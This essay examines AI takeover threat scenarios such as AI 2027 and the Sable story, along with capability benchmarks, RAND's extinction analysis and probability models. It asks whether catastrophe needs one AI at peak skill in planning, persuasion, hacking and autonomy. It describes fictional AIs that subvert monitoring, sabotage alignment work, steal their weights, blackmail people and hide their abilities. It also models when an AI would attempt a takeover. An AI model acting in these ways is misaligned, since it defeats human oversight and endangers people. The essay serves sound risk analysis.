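# AI threat scenarios that assume peak capability in planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy at once

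## What the scenarios assume

An AI threat scenario describes how artificial intelligence could do harm on a very large scale. It specifies which system acts, what it can do and what stands in its way. Many of the best-known scenarios centre on one AI system that makes long-range plans, persuades people to help it, breaks into computers and works for months without supervision. The separate abilities a scenario relies on, such as these four, are its component capabilities. The joint-peak assumption is that one system matches the best AI performance in every component capability at the same time.

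People can make this assumption without noticing. News of AI progress tends to cover one ability at a time, such as a hacking result one month and a persuasion study the next. These results often come from different models, but it is easy to imagine a single system with all of the abilities.

AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, depicts such a machine. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, through successive models named Agent-1 to Agent-5. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing its Chinese rival, and by mid-2028 a single collective of Agent-5 copies is far beyond the top human geniuses in every field. By then it has outmanoeuvred the committee that oversees it, subverted the monitoring system and become a trusted adviser to most senior officials in Washington. It persuades the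 US military to give it a part in weapons development, and it directs the building of robot factories in detail. Finally, it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart on a joint successor that serves neither country.

### The component capabilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early list of such abilities, which he called superpowers, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes how each would help an AI take control of the world. Intelligence amplification would let the AI improve its own mind, and strategizing would help it achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. It would use social manipulation to win support and escape human control, and hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research would give it military force and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for the rest.

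Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. He expects the skill profiles of AIs to differ widely, and he does not assume that an AI starts with all six superpowers. But he thinks one strong skill could produce others. For example, an AI that is good at AI research might build itself social skills. In his takeover sequence, the AI first becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and perhaps acquires the missing superpowers in the process.

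The list that most later work uses comes from Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. The authors, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, wanted developers to test their models for abilities that could contribute to extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They named nine dangerous capabilities:

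- cyber-offence: finding and exploiting weaknesses in software or hardware, and evading detection once inside a network
- deception: constructing believable lies, keeping track of what to withhold, passing for a human
- persuasion and manipulation: shifting people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not
- political strategy: the social modelling and planning that it takes to gain influence among many actors
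- weapons acquisition: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones
- long-horizon planning: making plans with many interdependent steps and adapting them when something goes wrong
- AI development: building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones to dangerous tasks
- situational awareness: knowing that it is a model, and telling training, testing and real use apart
- self-proliferation: breaking out of its environment, earning money, buying computing power and running many other AI systems with it

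Several of the nine capabilities rely on others. A model capable of self-proliferation, for example, would also need a fair amount of skill in hacking and planning. A high score on a test of one capability may therefore depend on another.

Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, and left the question of which combinations are worst to further research. They did not require one model to have every capability, since a user, hired workers or another AI can supply a missing skill. The difference between a model and a system therefore matters. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its tools, instructions, safeguards, budget and access. A persuasive model cannot persuade anyone if its system gives it no way to contact people, and a system whose main model cannot hack may include another model that can.

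One rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned (pursues goals its developers did not intend). Separate tests assess whether a model is inclined to do harm. The assumption that a model has peak capability in planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy at once likewise concerns only what the model is able to do.

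### What two detailed scenarios give their AIs

AI 2027 ends with Agent-5, but the earlier models in the story have much less even skills. Agent-1 knows more facts than any human and practically every programming language. Its training in coding and web browsing also made it a good hacker, and it could give real help to terrorists designing a bioweapon. Yet it does badly at even simple long tasks, such as beating a video game it has not played before. Researchers use the term "jaggedness" for this unevenness in an AI system's abilities compared with the usual human pattern.

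In *AI 2027*, the AIs' abilities remain uneven for most of the year. In January, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering AI experiments, but only as good as the 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at choosing which experiments to run. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, though thousands of copies can work in parallel. It might be able to escape and copy itself, but the safety team cannot tell how well it would do over the following weeks. Agent-3, in March, codes better than any human but is still weak at research judgement and large-scale coordination. *AI 2027* attributes the weak research judgement to slow feedback and a lack of training data. By September, Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research and has superhuman hacking ability, but it is an imperfect schemer, and tests find signs that it is sabotaging alignment work.

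Even Agent-5 is strongest in AI research at first, where a single copy is twice as far beyond the best human genius as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist. It has had no explicit training in other fields, but it can teach itself to exceed the top experts if it gets the chance. The scenario places a superhuman coder in March 2027 and artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December. So it assumes peak capability in planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy at once only from the end of 2027.

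In *AI 2027*, the decision that leads to humanity losing control is made before Agent-5 exists. In October the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. To do this, Agent-4 needs to be very good at AI research and trusted by people who are in a hurry. *AI 2027* also says, in a note on persuasion, that its story would make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and lobbying as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the plot does not need the peak persuasive ability it gives Agent-5. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the text for general readers, expects the skills to start to matter one after another. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that AI will scare people with hacking before it does so with bioterrorism.

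*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its middle part follows Sable, a model that the fictional company Galvanic trains and then runs overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Sable starts with some large advantages. According to passages from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it has a human-like long-term memory and a "parallel scaling law", meaning it performs better the more machines it runs on. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when the book came out, but it holds back to avoid attention.

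The scenario also assumes that one system, Sable, is highly capable at planning, persuasion, hacking and acting autonomously. In SuperSummary's account of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and gets money and chips through some mix of theft, fraud and blackmail. It befriends lonely people, runs scams, takes freelance jobs under false identities, bribes researchers and sabotages rival AI companies.

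Yet Yudkowsky and Soares limit what Sable can do. It cannot safely redesign itself, because ordinary training would change its goals and it is not intelligent enough to make the changes by hand. It cannot reach some military laboratories, because their networks have no outside connection. To get a virus, it builds a separate version of itself that is smarter in biomedicine but less capable elsewhere, to keep it obedient. For most of the story, then, Sable is not the best AI at everything, since the specialist model it controls is better at biology. Sable comes to understand its own workings only three years after leaving the laboratory, and then rewrites itself and becomes a superintelligence.

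In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they included this slow middle stage because they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario among the plausible ones. They add that the story could have leapt straight from the overnight run to superintelligence. According to SuperSummary, the book's coda treats Sable's methods as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. The limits on Sable are therefore weak evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but they do show that two writers who believe in peak capability in all four areas at once could write a plausible route to catastrophe in which it arrives last.

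### Stipulation, forecast and composite

These scenarios, and the arguments people build on them, contain the joint-peak assumption in different forms, and different evidence bears on each.

Some authors posit a superintelligence that excels at everything and ask what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, where they compare such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person playing against Stockfish cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win, and they argue that the same holds for an AI that steers events in the real world. Benchmark scores from current models cannot refute the assumption of superintelligence, because it is not about current models. A critic has to dispute either that anyone will build such a system or that the consequences would follow.

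AI 2027 is a forecast, so it is easier to test against evidence. It predicts that one line of models will come to lead in everything, because skill at AI research will come first and then improve the other skills. Its dates have been revised since publication, but the order of events matters more here. The forecast gains support if models that improve at coding also tend to improve at persuasion and planning, and loses support if specialist models, like Sable's biologist, stay ahead in their own fields.

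The remaining form, the best-of-each composite, uses present-day data and is the easiest to adopt by mistake. It is a capability profile that combines the top score on each test, whichever model or setting produced it. A single model matches this profile only if it has or shares the top score on every test. Suppose model A scores 90 on hacking and 40 on persuasion, while model B scores 50 and 80. The composite scores 90 on hacking and 80 on persuasion, though neither model achieves both.

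### A composite worked through

A real example makes the problem easier to see. On 22 January 2026 two campaigning organisations, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched a website that tracks how close AI has come to being able to take over, as Otto announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (2026). They started from the nine capabilities of Shevlane and colleagues, went through dozens of public benchmarks and matched the most rigorous and relevant ones to the list. They split weapons acquisition into chemical and biological weapons and had no benchmark for deception, so the number of rows is still nine. TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page showed these leading scores on 3 April 2026:

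| Capability | Benchmark | Leading score | Model or system | Months without update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons development | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Biological weapons development | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Cyber-offence | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro preview with PiEvolve | 4 |
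| Long-horizon planning | METR Horizon Benchmark | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5 with crowd forecast | 7 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |

Six models hold the nine records. Claude Opus 4.5 has three, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has two, and four other models have one each. In two of the records, the model had outside help. The AI development score belongs to a Google model running inside PiEvolve, scaffolding (software that steers a model through a task) from Fractal AI Research. In political strategy, GPT-5 had a crowd's forecast to work from.

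The table shows little about any single system. It gives Claude Opus 4.5's results on virology, planning and situational awareness. On the other six benchmarks, the model either scored no higher than the figure shown or never took the test, and the table does not distinguish the two cases. On any test it did not take, it might have scored well above the figure shown, even where Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the record 13 months earlier.

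The composite can therefore overstate a single system, because it combines several models' strengths, and understate a recent one wherever the tests are out of date. For the same reason, the six names don't prove that models specialise, since they may only reflect who ran which test and when. The makers know this and deliberately display the age of each score. In *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, they complain that nobody had run RepliBench for almost a year and that the latest models' scores on many leading benchmarks are unknown.

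The percentages also don't share a scale. The evaluator METR measures planning by the length of the tasks that an AI can complete, so the 12% must have been converted from an amount of time, and it doesn't show that AI was worse at planning than at persuasion in 2025. Some of the tests measure the ability in their row only indirectly. Shevlane and colleagues suggested forecasting competitions as one sign of political strategy, but predicting an election is much easier than winning one. Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. It is unknown where those points lie on the nine scales, and TakeOverBench says the same of its danger thresholds.

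The website also fits a curve to each benchmark's successive records and projects it forward, which extends the composite into the future. If all nine curves passed some danger level in the same year, that would mean that for each capability at least one model had reached that level, though possibly a different model each time.

TakeOverBench describes four takeover scenarios with different requirements and does not claim that one system has all nine scores. The scenario involving weapons of mass destruction lists seven capabilities, and the one involving persuasion lists six. Takeover by self-improvement needs only AI development, and in the remaining scenario several AIs in powerful positions collude. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* states that such scenarios become possible once "AIs", in the plural, have the listed capabilities, which leaves open whether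 one AI must have them all.

In April 2026, the oldest of these scores were more than a year old and the newest were four months old. The table therefore covers 2025 and does not show what later models can do.

### Possession, joint use and affordable use

The assumption of peak capability in planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy at once combines three questions that need separate evidence, so even an up-to-date table with one model in every row would leave much unanswered.

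Possession means that one model has all the component capabilities. To establish it, researchers have to give the same model every test, under conditions that bring out what it can do. They often test with safeguards off, meaning the developer has disabled the filters against misuse, to measure the most the model can do. The results are good evidence of possession, but much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could get from the same model with the filters on.

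Joint use concerns whether the model can combine its capabilities in one task. Leaderboards mostly record a model's ceiling, the best it can do in favourable conditions, but a long operation depends on its floor, the level it reaches reliably. If a plan has ten steps and the system gets each one right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds about 35% of the time. A system that notices its failures and tries again will do better, unless a failed step alerts the defenders. Joint use also requires abilities that no test of a single skill covers, such as keeping a false identity consistent over weeks while carrying out a break-in under it.

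Affordable use means that someone can run the system in that way at a price and speed that make the scenario work. Both stories meet this condition by giving the system large amounts of hardware. In AI 2027, Agent-5 runs as 400,000 copies on OpenBrain's own computers, and access to it is at first expensive and restricted. The public gets Agent-3-mini in July 2027, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-3 but less capable. In the book, Sable does its overnight thinking on 200,000 GPUs, but its central copy has 2,000 after the escape. Sable performs better on more machines, so this copy should be a weaker thinker than the one in the laboratory, even though both have the same weights. It can, however, call on the copies that Galvanic's customers are running.

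## How many capabilities a catastrophe needs

A system that matched the best AI in each of planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy would be dangerous, but a less capable system might be too. How capable it would need to be depends partly on the harm. Killing every human being requires more capability than seizing control of human institutions, which requires more than causing one very deadly epidemic.

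The number of capabilities a catastrophe needs also depends on how the steps fit together. In a conjunctive scenario, an AI has to do several things, such as escape, raise money, win over officials and stay hidden, and each extra step makes the scenario less likely. In a disjunctive scenario, any one of several routes is enough, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack or a slow transfer of power to machines, so each extra route makes a catastrophe more likely. People who argue about whether to assume peak capability in every area at once often have different structures in mind.

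### Planning for the strongest adversary

The best argument for assuming peak capability in all four areas comes from computer security. A defender who underestimates an attacker usually finds out when the attack succeeds, and after an AI takeover nobody would be able to correct the mistake.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes ordinary paranoia as imagining attacks, including odd or clever ones, and blocking each of them. It contrasts this with the harder habit of defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. One such assumption is that an AI can hack but cannot persuade. It may rest on a weak test, or be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

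Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* takes the assumption of peak capability to its limit. It asks developers to imagine that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If that would end badly, he argues, they have written a program that in some sense wants to hurt them and is held back only by ignorance and weakness, and they should write a different one. The test is a stress test, like loading a bridge far beyond its expected traffic, and doesn't predict what any AI can do.

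According to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, people assume the worst case for several different reasons and often confuse them. One reason is that an adversary is optimising against the defender. If ten clever people check the actions that a hostile AI proposes, the AI will look for a harmful action that all ten miss, so the checkers can't rely on harmful actions being rare. Another reason is that a method that works in the worst case also works in milder ones. Cryptographers therefore assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is seldom true. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often far easier to reason about than realistic cases.

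Another argument is that if the odds of survival follow an S-shaped curve as safety research advances, extra work helps most where the odds are about even. By this reasoning, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe well below 50% should prepare for worlds that are worse than they expect, while someone who puts it well above 50% should prepare for worlds that are better.

People sometimes conclude too much from these reasons, which are not evidence that a system with peak capability in all four areas at once is likely. A hostile optimiser will attack the weakest point it can reach, but that doesn't mean it has every ability. Generality is a reason to design against an all-capable AI without believing that one exists. The argument about effort can support milder scenarios as easily as extreme ones.

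In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2010) objects to worst-case thinking as a whole because it covers only half of the cost-benefit calculation. It demands proof that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can give. It also supports any policy and its opposite, since a nuclear plant could melt down, but a country without the plant could run short of power and collapse. The computer scientist James Mickens made the point as a joke, which Schneier (2015) shared in *Mickens on Security*. Mickens complained of threat models whose villains have "fantastic (yet oddly constrained) powers", and wrote that in the real world the adversary is either Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, or not-Mossad, and that a good password will probably do against not-Mossad.

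Schneier's objection matters for AI because preparing for one worst case can make another more likely. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives an example. Some risks are a reason to restrict advanced models to governments and trusted parties, but doing so could worsen the concentration of power, which calls for wide access and more transparency. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* likewise expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and not in others, so planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely.

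Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that some protections, such as encryption, require few resources and work against both weak and strong adversaries. This argument is strong for measures like guarding a model's weights or checking that a safety method still works when the AI knows about it. It is weak for closing down open research, which has large downsides and a benefit that depends on how likely the scenario is.

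### Long chains of steps

Other critics say that takeover scenarios have many steps and that their writers accept the hard ones with too little scrutiny. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes a lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could go from their current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat.

The missing steps are often physical or social. A new weapon needs raw materials, factories, repeated tests and know-how that people acquire only by making things. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and an AI building a weapon in secret would lack most of the industrial support that project had. Persuasion is difficult too. Napoleon and Genghis Khan drew followers partly through personal presence and a record of success, while an AI would have to rely on text, video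 or a human front man who could betray it. A government could also freeze the money that pays the AI's helpers. Social skill does not obviously come with skill at solving problems, so a scenario that gives its AI both should explain where the social skill came from.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether intelligence readily brings power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to other people's discoveries and to the institutions around him. An AI's power would similarly depend on the rights, positions and access that people chose to give it. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and that the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John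 von Neumann did not shorten it drastically. Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance, and in others an AI should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own.

Grace presents these as gaps that someone might fill. She guesses that AI systems would easily beat humans at learning recorded knowledge and at coordinating with one another, and she thinks they could move extremely fast in fields limited mainly by thinking. Her comparison with the Manhattan Project also concerns an individual AI, and scenario writers rarely rely on one. Agent-5 in AI 2027, for example, has many copies and is more like a society than a single genius. This reply weakens the argument from factories and laboratory tests less, because extra copies do not make steel cool faster or shorten a virus's incubation period.

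### RAND's four requirements

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report that tried to set out the steps by which AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

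The RAND team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. It considered disease a more plausible route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this a true extinction threat, though the report also says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

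From these cases the team drew up four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants, through the computers that run them
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and do not detect it

Vermeer writes that an AI would fail without all four capabilities (planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy), but that someone could plausibly create an AI that has them all, perhaps by accident.

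RAND's list therefore requires every item at once, but it is quite different from the joint-peak assumption. The objective is a goal, not a capability. Control of physical systems might come from hacking, or from owners who willingly connect the AI to their machinery. Survival without maintainers depends heavily on robots and power stations, which planning skill alone can't supply. Long-range planning is missing from the list, although an AI could hardly hide the production of hundreds of megatons of gas without it. Each item also sets a threshold. The AI has to be persuasive enough to get help and avoid discovery, which might take much less skill than the most persuasive AI has.

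Combining methods also loosens the requirements. In an example The Sociable takes from the report, a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The attacker would then need less biological capability but more access to weapons.

The Existential Risk Observatory, one of the two groups behind TakeOverBench, thinks RAND set its threshold too high. Its response, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. In the Observatory's view, an AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. RAND itself uses a lower threshold in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness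 and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

The Observatory is right that loss of control needs fewer abilities than direct extermination, but the Rotterdam figure exaggerates how few. The figure covers only the deaths, not the army that had already invaded or the air force that could bomb the next city. To get a surrender on those terms, an AI would need a comparable way to make its threats credible, or enough influence not to need threats.

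### The arithmetic of steps

Suppose a plan has n steps, with success rates p₁ to pₙ. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one tells nothing about the others, the chance that they all succeed is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Without independence, the chance P that they all succeed can lie anywhere in this range:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ the smallest p

The upper limit holds because a plan cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities, 1 − p₁, 1 − p₂ and so on. The plan therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 minus that sum.

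Suppose a hypothetical plan has five steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the plan succeeds 59% of the time. Its chance of success could be as high as 90%, if a single cause makes all five steps succeed or fail together, or as low as 50%, if each step fails in a different tenth of attempts. With ten such steps, the range is 0 to 90%. A long list of steps is therefore weak evidence about a scenario's probability unless we know how the steps are related.

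Critics who multiply modest probabilities for each step of a scenario can easily go wrong. The probability for the second step should be its chance of success given that the first has succeeded. An AI that has escaped from a guarded laboratory and stayed hidden for months has shown considerable skill, which should raise the estimate for whatever it tries next. Forgetting this is part of what people in the field call the multiple-stage fallacy. How much it matters depends on whether AI abilities rise and fall together, which researchers study by analyzing benchmark scores statistically.

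The same caution applies to arguments for doom. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) argues that survival requires many conditions to hold together. In his account, the world must allow a safe strategy and leave some organisation enough time to carry it out. Researchers must see every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organisation that builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything people can) must tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking. Soares puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI above 90%.

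In a hypothetical case where survival requires meeting five conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met, humanity's chance of survival is 17% if the conditions are independent, but could be anywhere from 0 to 70% if they are not. Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated and that the real chance of survival is higher than the product of their probabilities. He thinks they are correlated because they all depend on humanity's general competence. He has a low opinion of that competence, citing the US government's response to COVID, and this opinion supports his estimate more than the number of conditions does.

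### Many routes and a few crucial abilities

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) writes that most discussion follows one plot, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He agrees with the critics that any single takeover story is unlikely, and concedes that this one has "lots of burdensome details". But his response is to study the alternatives, any one of which could end in disaster.

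Sotala's main idea is crucial capabilities, the abilities a takeover requires. People worry about superintelligence because it would have these abilities, so an AI that had only these should worry them just as much. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good an AI must be at one of them depends on the defences. An AI whose skill at making bioweapons would be disastrous in a world with poor biodefence might do limited damage in a better-prepared one. In some positions an AI would need no unusual skill, just as a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

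Bostrom calls the power to dominate the world completely a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala adds a lesser level, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning ten million or more deaths. Some routes to catastrophe also don't involve an escape. Owners might release an AI because it makes money, because they trust it, or because they are desperate. Or it might stay officially confined while a company follows all of its advice. In one of Sotala's examples, Google lets a strategy AI guide its decisions until the company is too powerful for anyone to stop. That AI needs excellent judgement and Google's trust, but it never has to break out or hide from its owners.

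*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI policy publication *Transformer*, argues that nearer-term threats such as new bioweapons and large cyberattacks do not require general intelligence. For example, it says an expert with bad intentions could develop a bioweapon using a model that is strong in biology and mediocre at everything else. But it concedes that loss of control does depend on AGI. The bioweapon scenario requires so little of the AI because a human chooses the goal, makes the plan and does the physical work. Without that person, the AI would have to do all of this itself or find someone else to do it.

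*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, examines how limited an autonomous AI could be and still be dangerous. It rules out advanced nanotechnology and runaway self-improvement, and assumes the AI can manipulate people only as well as the most skilled human con artist. The AI keeps its speed, memory and superior strategic planning, and the essay still finds plausible routes to disaster. It compares the AI to an army, which can be stronger than another without being better in every respect, and argues that the AI needs "the right mix of capabilities". The AI could also use specialised systems for jobs they do better, as people do.

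This is useful evidence that a catastrophe doesn't need peak persuasion. It is weaker evidence that a narrow system would be enough, because the AI in the essay lacks the most extreme capabilities but can still perform any cognitive task that any living human can, a hundred times faster. The essay also assumes that safety research has failed and that somebody has given the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable.

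Other disjunctive arguments concern how an AI would surpass people, not how it would then defeat them. According to MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough for an AGI skilled in science and engineering to outperform humans quickly. This does not establish that the AGI could also overpower them. The commenter titotal raised this problem with Soares's argument, saying that it treated the rogue AI's victory as almost certain without listing it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares with editing, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that needed about 72 hours of practice against itself to surpass some 2,500 years of human thinking about the game. His reply appeals to overwhelming ability, so the disjunctive argument here relies on an assumption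 much like the one it seemed to make unnecessary.

A more general difficulty is that the routes may not be independent. If four hypothetical routes each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. If they are not independent, that chance can be anywhere from 10%, when all four succeed or fail together, to 40%, when no two can succeed together. Routes that rely on hacking, bioweapons or blackmail may all require the AI to keep running on computers that its opponents do not control, so defenders who can deny it those computers would block all three. Sotala's argument still holds in a weaker form, because the routes on which people willingly give an AI power, or on which a person misuses it, do not have that requirement, and defences against escape would not block them.

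### When a takeover might fail

The number of capabilities also affects whether an AI would attempt a takeover. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and much of Yudkowsky's work, the argument for expecting an attempt relies on an AI so capable that it could take over easily, by many different methods and with near-certain success. Such an AI would need only a slight preference for being in charge to attempt a takeover. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tasked with making at least one million paperclips seizes the world's resources to check and recheck that it has made enough. If the seizure carried even a small risk of getting the AI shut down and its paperclips destroyed, the AI would do better to leave the world alone.

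A simple model shows what changes when success is uncertain. Let S be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value it places on a failed one, and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. Let C be the weight of its inhibitions, meaning how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. If p is the chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile for the AI when

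pS + (1 − p)F − C > B, or equivalently p > (B − F + C) / (S − F)

Suppose, for illustration, that S is 100, F is 0, B is 90 and C is 5. The AI should attempt a takeover only if p, its chance of success, is above 95%. If success is certain, F drops out of the calculation, and the gain of 10 outweighs the inhibitions of 5. Weakness in one ability can therefore matter a great deal, because it may lower p from near certainty to a level where peaceful work, trade or lawfully building wealth is the better choice.

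An AI with many ways to win can also choose one that its inhibitions do not cover. For example, if training has made it unwilling to lie, it might find a plan that contains no statement it counts as a lie. If it can win only by deceiving its overseers, an imperfect aversion to deception might be enough to stop it. An AI with peak capability in planning, persuasion, hacking and autonomy has both a high chance of success and many routes to it, while an AI with uneven capabilities may have neither.

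Sotala gives a reason to doubt that weaker AIs would wait. If several AI projects exist, a rival may move first, so an AI may act on a slim chance because its chances will only get worse. In the model above, this lowers B, the value of the peaceful alternative. If B is 10 instead of 90, the hypothetical AI should act at any chance above 15%. Sotala imagines a series of such desperate attempts, each failing to conquer the world but doing catastrophic damage before anyone contains it. An AI that overestimates its own abilities could make a similar attempt even without a rival.

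Developers may eventually build AIs that can take over easily, whatever the incentives of earlier ones. Until then, developers can influence whether an AI attempts a takeover by improving the peaceful alternative, making an attempt more likely to fail and strengthening the AI's inhibitions. AIs that have good reason to cooperate could also help with safety research and computer security before much stronger systems arrive. This strategy is for a period of limited capability, whose length depends on how quickly AIs' weak abilities catch up with their strong ones.

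### Two models and a second try

Simple arithmetic can show the error in a best-of-each composite. In this example, an operation needs one successful break-in and one successful act of persuasion. Converted to success rates, the earlier scores give model A 0.9 at hacking and 0.4 at persuasion, and model B 0.5 and 0.8. These numbers and those in the table are invented, and the calculations treat hacking and persuasion as independent.

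| Who carries out the operation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with the best score on each ability | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Model A alone | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Model B alone | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A hacks and B persuades, with a handoff that works 80% of the time | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Model A alone, three independent tries | 1 − 0.64³ | 0.74 |
| Model A alone, three tries, each failure halving the next chance | 1 − 0.64 × 0.82 × 0.91 | 0.52 |

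If the two steps are independent, the composite has nearly twice the success rate of the better single model. Without that assumption, the limits given earlier still apply: A's chance of success is between 0.3 and 0.4, B's is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the composite's is between 0.7 and 0.8. The composite is therefore more likely to succeed than either model alone, however the two steps are related.

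A threat can also come from several models working together. If A does the hacking and B does the persuading, the pair has the composite's abilities and does worse only when the handoff between them fails. For example, B might talk an employee into describing a company's network, and A would have to receive the description, understand it and use it before the company changed anything. If the handoff works 80% of the time, the pair succeeds in 58% of attempts. The pair does better than B alone as long as the handoff works more than about 56% of the time. A person can also supply a missing capability, for example by planning for a system that has strong technical skills but little strategic sense. How well real agents work in groups and how often systems complete such combined tasks are empirical questions.

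Repetition can also make up for a weak ability. If model A makes three independent attempts, at least one succeeds 74% of the time, slightly more often than a single attempt by the composite. Model A could do nearly as well by repeating only persuasion, its weak step. If it approaches three people in turn, and a refusal by one does not affect the next, it persuades at least one 78% of the time. With a single break-in, the whole operation then succeeds 71% of the time.

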